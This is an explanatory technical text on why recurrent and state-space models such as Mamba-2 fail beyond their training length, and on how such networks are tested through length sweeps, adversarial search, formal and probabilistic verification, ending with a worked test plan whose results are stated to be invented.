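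Buitrago Ruiz and Gu explain these results with the unexplored states hypothesis. Training starts every sequence from a state of all zeros and stops at the training length, so the model learns to make good predictions only from the states that arise within that length. With enough training, it overfits to those states. A longer text then leads it into states it has never had to predict from.

### Starting from another sequence's final state

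If this hypothesis is right, training a model on more realistic starting states should improve it, even if the training sequences stay short. This is easy to try with a linear recurrence, because a starting state h₀ only adds the term AₜAₜ₋₁…A₁h₀ to each later state hₜ.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu gave the official Mamba-2 models 100 further training steps, about 0.02% of their original training, with four kinds of starting state. They then tested the models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens:

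| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise with the average and spread of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence | Generalizes | Generalizes | Generalizes |
| Final state of the previous part of the same text | Generalizes | Generalizes | Generalizes |

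The repair worked better the closer the starting states were to real ones. The third method, called state passing, did about as well as the fourth, although it never showed the model a continuous long text. This supports the hypothesis, because realistic starting states are what the two methods have in common.

After 500 more training steps with state passing, models originally trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens worked on texts of 128,000 tokens. One in ten sequences in this extra training still started from a zero state, so that the models would also keep working without earlier text. The spread of the hidden values no longer changed much after position 2,048. But the 130-million-parameter model had larger states after this training than before it at almost every position, so a large state does not cause the failure by itself. A tester should look for states that differ from those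 in training, whatever their size.

A model can have good perplexity on long texts without being able to use everything in them. A small Mamba-2 model was trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and then tested on sequences of 300. State passing raised the share of characters it copied correctly from 27% to 47%, but it still got more than half of them wrong. A length sweep should therefore include the task the model will be used for.

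### A state too large to need forgetting

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain the same kind of failure differently. They argue that Mamba-2's state is so large relative to its training length that the model can store almost everything and never has to learn to forget. On longer texts, they say, old information then interferes with new.

Researchers tested recurrent models' recall by hiding a five-digit number in a long text and asking for it. All but the smallest recalled it almost perfectly in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but accuracy was poor or zero in texts longer than 16,000 tokens. The models failed even when the number was near the end of the text. Fading memory can't explain this, because it should affect the oldest information first.

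Interference between stored items can also cause recall errors. Mamba-2 stores items under keys, as DeltaNet does, and keys interfere with one another unless they are at right angles. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another. If the keys were random, the items equally strong, and the network forgot nothing, k other items would add an error of about √(k/128) times the size of the item being recalled. The error would be as large as the item itself with 128 other items, and 8 times as large with 8,192. Real networks store most tokens more weakly than the important ones, so they can process more tokens before the error gets this large.

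Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the first token remained. In one layer of Mamba-2, three of the eight heads they plotted retained more than 99.7% of it after 8,000 tokens. At that rate of loss, those heads would retain about 95% after 128,000 tokens.

Forcing the models to forget helped, even without retraining. One method multiplied the retention factor by 0.9999 at every step, which by itself leaves 45% of an item after 8,000 tokens and 4% after 32,000. It also weakened the storage of new items, and made predictions on short texts worse. Another method kept only the last r tokens in the state by subtracting the older part:

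windowed state = hₜ − (share of hₜ₋ᵣ still left) × hₜ₋ᵣ

This subtraction is exact because a linear recurrence simply adds up the contributions of its inputs.

Finally, they trained models with different state sizes on sequences of different lengths. For each size, they found a training length above which the model handled prompts of a million tokens. This length grew linearly with state size, and a model with a state of 10 million numbers would need training sequences of about 47,000 tokens. The linear fit is close, but it is based on only about five model sizes.

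### What would separate the two accounts

The accounts agree on most of the facts. Both groups found that short training sequences cause the failure, that larger models need longer sequences, that the failure appears late in training, and that the hidden states change beyond the training length. Both describe the failure as a kind of overfitting.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report that the official Mamba-2 models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, while Chen and colleagues put the length at about 8,000. If 2,048 is right, the models could recall the hidden number in texts about four times as long as those in training.

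Much of the evidence fits either explanation. Keeping only the last r tokens removes interference, but it also returns the model to the kind of state it had in training. Chen and colleagues describe their threshold as the training length at which a model learns to forget, but they identified it by checking whether the loss stayed low on long prompts. The unexplored states hypothesis also predicts that training on longer sequences would keep this loss low.

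The forgetting account may still hold even though state passing works with short training sequences. Chen and colleagues found that the 780-million-parameter model still failed with training sequences shorter than 128,000 tokens, whereas state passing fixed it with sequences of 2,048. But one test used prompts of a million tokens and the other stopped at 32,000. The short sequences may also have carried a long history through their starting states. If each starting state includes what earlier sequences left behind, and one in ten starts again from zero, a state reflects ten sequences on average, or about 20,000 tokens. The model may therefore have learned to forget because its state was already full.

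Measuring how much the models retain before and after state passing is one way to tell the explanations apart. A better test would repeat state passing with the retention factors held fixed. If the models still generalized, learning to forget could not be the reason. If they failed to generalize, forgetting would be necessary, though it might matter because it keeps the state within a familiar range.

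Both accounts lead to nearly the same tests. A tester would measure the states and the loss by position, and check whether the model still retains recent information after processing a long text.

### Searching for the worst input

Random tests rarely find a failure that happens only when many small details of the input occur together. A search for such a failure adapts the training method to change the input instead of the weights. It computes the slope of the network's score with respect to each input value, then changes the values in the direction that makes the answer worse. It repeats this until the network fails or the changes reach an agreed limit.

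A gradient search can find failures that random testing would rarely find. For example, the single neuron hₜ = tanh(1.25·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) stores one bit as the sign of h. Suppose it starts at its positive stable state of 0.71 and receives noise of either +0.1 or −0.1 at every step. The sign can flip within 23 steps only if all 23 inputs are −0.1. Random testing would find that sequence about once in 8.4 million attempts. A gradient search finds it immediately, because lowering any input lowers the final state.

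Real networks have similar weaknesses. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on speech recognition systems that add small, carefully chosen noise to a recording. One attack succeeded every time against DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech-to-text system. Others worked when the altered recordings were played in the real world. Random background noise of the same strength would be very unlikely to have the same effect.

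If a search finds an input that makes the network fail, anyone can confirm the failure by running that input, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the network is reliable. The search may have started from the wrong inputs or stopped too early. It can also miss failures when gradients vanish, because the gradients then don't indicate how to change the input, even when a larger change would change the answer. Testers can reduce this problem by starting from many different inputs and trying large changes as well as small ones.

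Sequences of symbols need a different method because no value lies halfway between two letters. The program can replace, insert or delete one symbol at a time and keep the changes that bring the network closer to an error. The counterexample search used with L\* is another option.

### Carrying bounds from step to step

Formal verification tries to prove that no failure exists within a set of inputs. The usual property to check is robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when every input changes by no more than a chosen amount. *POPQORN* (2019) contrasts verification, which finds a size of change below which no attack can work, with attacks, which show how small a harmful change can be. For the neuron above, inputs smaller than 0.078 can never flip the stored bit and inputs of 0.1 can, so the true limit is between 0.078 and 0.1.

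A verifier starts with the range of possible inputs and computes a range for the hidden state after the first step. It uses that range to compute the next one, and so on to the output. If every output in the final range gives the same answer, this proves that the network gives that answer for every input in the starting range.

The ranges have to include every state the network can reach, but they usually include others too. The simpler hand-built parity network at w = 1 shows how quickly this extra room can grow. Suppose the stored value is somewhere from 0.95 to 1 and the next three symbols are all 1s. The simplest method bounds each ReLU term separately and then subtracts the results:

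| Symbols read | States the network can reach | Range from the simple method | Can the method prove the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | Yes, odd |
| 1 | 0 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.10 | Yes, even |
| 11 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.75 to 1.10 | Yes, odd |
| 111 | 0 to 0.05 | −0.45 to 0.60 | No |

The calculated range widens even though the real states never spread out, because the method allows one ReLU term to take its largest value while the other takes its smallest. That combination cannot occur in the network, because both terms depend on the same number.

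*POPQORN* avoids much of this by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connection between units. It handles simple networks, LSTMs and GRUs. Cert-RNN, a later tool, tracks the connections with a shape called a zonotope. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), its bounds are tighter than *POPQORN*'s and it runs at least 19 times faster.

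Straight lines still leave a gap when a ReLU might be either on or off. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, give an example in which the input v to a ReLU lies between −0.04 and 0.09. The verifier then knows only that

0.69v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ 0.69v + 0.028

The gap of 0.028 is small, but the recurrent weights carry it into every later step. If each step multiplied the existing gap by 1.1 and added another 0.028, the gap would reach 1.6 after 20 steps.

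Lin and Hong reduce the gap by splitting the problem into two cases, one where v is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is known exactly in each case, and proving both cases proves the whole. Each split can double the work, so their program splits only a few units, chosen for their influence on the answer. It starts with early steps because errors there affect all the later ones.

LSTMs are harder to verify because they multiply one non-linear function by another, and no simple formula gives the best flat bound on the product. Ryou and colleagues fit a plane to sampled points and then shift it until it is a valid bound everywhere. Their program, PROVER, also adjusts the bounds to suit the property being proved. They used it to verify speech classifiers, which earlier tools could not handle.

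### What the tools can handle

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that exact methods for computing the states a network can reach work only for small networks. The latest results are still for small networks. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) computed exact reachable sets for a network of 12 recurrent ReLU units over 5 time steps. Four of the units modelled two carts joined by springs, and the other eight controlled them.

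The method adds an on-off variable for every ReLU that could be either on or off. By the fifth time step there were nine of these variables, which allows up to 512 combinations. The user can limit the number of variables to reduce computation. The program then treats the ReLUs with the widest gaps exactly and uses looser bounds for the rest.

The same calculation can run backwards. Zhang and Xu chose an unsafe region and computed every starting position from which the carts would reach it by the fifth step. Unlike a gradient search, this finds all the failures in the chosen set, or proves that there are none. But the proof is about the network's model of the carts, so it may not apply to real carts if they move differently.

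The table compares the sizes of networks in the two 2026 studies:

| Study | Networks | Steps | What a successful proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 12 ReLU units | 5 | Which states the modelled system can reach |
| Lin and Hong, simple networks | 16 to 128 units | 8 to 45 | Small changes to this input leave the answer the same |
| Lin and Hong, LSTMs | 4 to 32 units | 1 to 7 | The same |

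These networks are tiny compared with a language model, whose state may contain millions of numbers and whose texts run to thousands of tokens.

Splitting also succeeds less often as sequences grow. Lin and Hong gradually increased the allowed change to each of 50 images until the ordinary bounds failed, then tried splitting at that point. With 64 tanh units, splitting made the proof succeed for 30 of the 50 images when the network processed them in 8 steps, but for only 4 when it processed them in 32. Each success extended the proven change only to the size at which the ordinary bounds had first failed, so the gain may have been small.

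The verifier can run out of splits before it proves that a safe network is safe. Lin and Hong also included images that the network might have misclassified. If it did, a proof of robustness means only that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout.

Both of these studies fix the number of steps in advance. A proof that covers every length needs an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and stays true after any allowed step. The proof about regions for the sturdier parity network used an invariant. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, wrote a program that looks for invariants automatically. It turns the question about a recurrent network into simpler questions about networks without recurrence. It ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools, but the search can fail when the invariants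 it finds are too loose to prove the property.

### What probabilistic guarantees add

A verifier that uses loose ranges can report failures that could never happen. Suppose two hidden values each vary from 0 to 1 but are always equal. A verifier that gives each value its own range also includes states where they differ. If the network would do something dangerous only in those states, the verifier raises a false alarm.

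Testing matters most for networks that control something, because their hidden state depends on everything they have observed and done. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) fix the current observation and ask what share of the possible hidden states would lead to a bad action. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network.

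The program RNN-ProVe estimates the share of bad actions. It records hidden states while the network acts, trains a classifier to recognize states that could really occur, and tests the network's action on sampled states that the classifier accepts. The user chooses how accurate the estimate must be and how much confidence to require. When several networks work together, the program reports the network with the largest share of bad actions.

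A standard formula gives a sufficient number of independent samples. For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, keeping the error within 3 percentage points takes about 2,050 samples, and keeping it within 1 point takes about 18,400. The number of samples does not depend on the size of the network, so sampling can handle networks far too large for exact verification.

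A probabilistic result distinguishes a controller that fails from 0.1% of its states from one that fails from 40%, whereas "unsafe" describes both. But it allows rare failures, and it depends on how well the classifier recognizes realistic states. The share of realistic states that lead to failure also equals the chance of failure in use only if all those states are equally common. If the network spends half its time in a small group of dangerous states, the share could be tiny while the risk is high. Sampling states in proportion to how often they occur in real use avoids this problem, though it may miss rare states.

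### A test plan for one network

Suppose a factory wants to use a simple network with 32 tanh units to detect failing motor bearings. The network reads temperature and vibration once a second and raises an alarm when it detects a fault. Its training recordings lasted 600 seconds, but it should run for 76,800 seconds, or about 21 hours, without a restart. A possible plan, with invented results, looks like this:

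1. **Random sampling.** The testers run the network on 3,000 new recordings of 600 seconds, each from a different motor. Thirty contain a failing bearing. The network makes no mistakes.
2. **Length sweep.** They test eight lengths, doubling from 600 to 76,800 seconds, with 1,000 recordings at each length up to 9,600 and 100 at each longer one. The network makes no mistakes up to 9,600 seconds but gets 7 of 100 recordings wrong at 19,200. The spread of its hidden values starts to grow at about 12,000 seconds.
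3. **Worst-case search.** In 200 recordings, a program looks for sensor errors of up to 2% of the normal range that would change the alarm. It tries 20 starting points for each recording and finds none.
4. **Formal verification.** The testers choose 50 windows of 30 seconds and start each from a recorded hidden state. For sensor errors of up to 1%, the verifier proves that the final alarm decision can't change in 31 windows. It returns no answer for the other 19.
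5. **Probabilistic check.** They choose one dangerous vibration reading and apply it to 2,050 hidden states, each from a different motor in normal use. The network fails to raise the alarm from 8 of them, or 0.4%.

The sweep needs a stricter limit than a single sampling test because it gives the network eight chances to pass by luck. Replacing 3/n with 5.1/n keeps the overall confidence at 95%, whichever of the eight lengths the factory then chooses. The results would support these claims:

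| Test | Claim at 95% confidence, or with proof | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The network is wrong on fewer than 0.1% of similar recordings | It could miss up to about 10% of failing bearings, since only 30 recordings contained one |
| Length sweep | It is wrong on fewer than about 0.5% of recordings at each tested length up to 9,600 seconds | Other lengths and unusual inputs |
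| Worst-case search | None, beyond the fact that this search found no failure | Failures that another search might find |
| Formal verification | In 31 windows, no sensor error of up to 1% changes the final decision | Every other window and starting state, and whether the decision is right |
| Probabilistic check | The network misses this reading from at most about 3.4% of hidden states in normal use | Other readings, and states outside normal use |

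Given these results, the factory should not run the network for 21 hours without resetting its hidden state. It could reset the state every 9,600 seconds, but each reset erases any evidence of a slowly developing fault. A second copy, reset halfway between the first copy's resets, would reduce this problem because, after the first 4,800 seconds, one copy would always have at least 4,800 seconds of history.

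The developers could also try training from realistic starting states. That would change the weights, so the testers would have to repeat all five tests, with new recordings for the sampling and the sweep. They should also collect many more recordings of failing bearings. To show that the network misses fewer than 1% of them, they would need to test it on about 300 with no misses.
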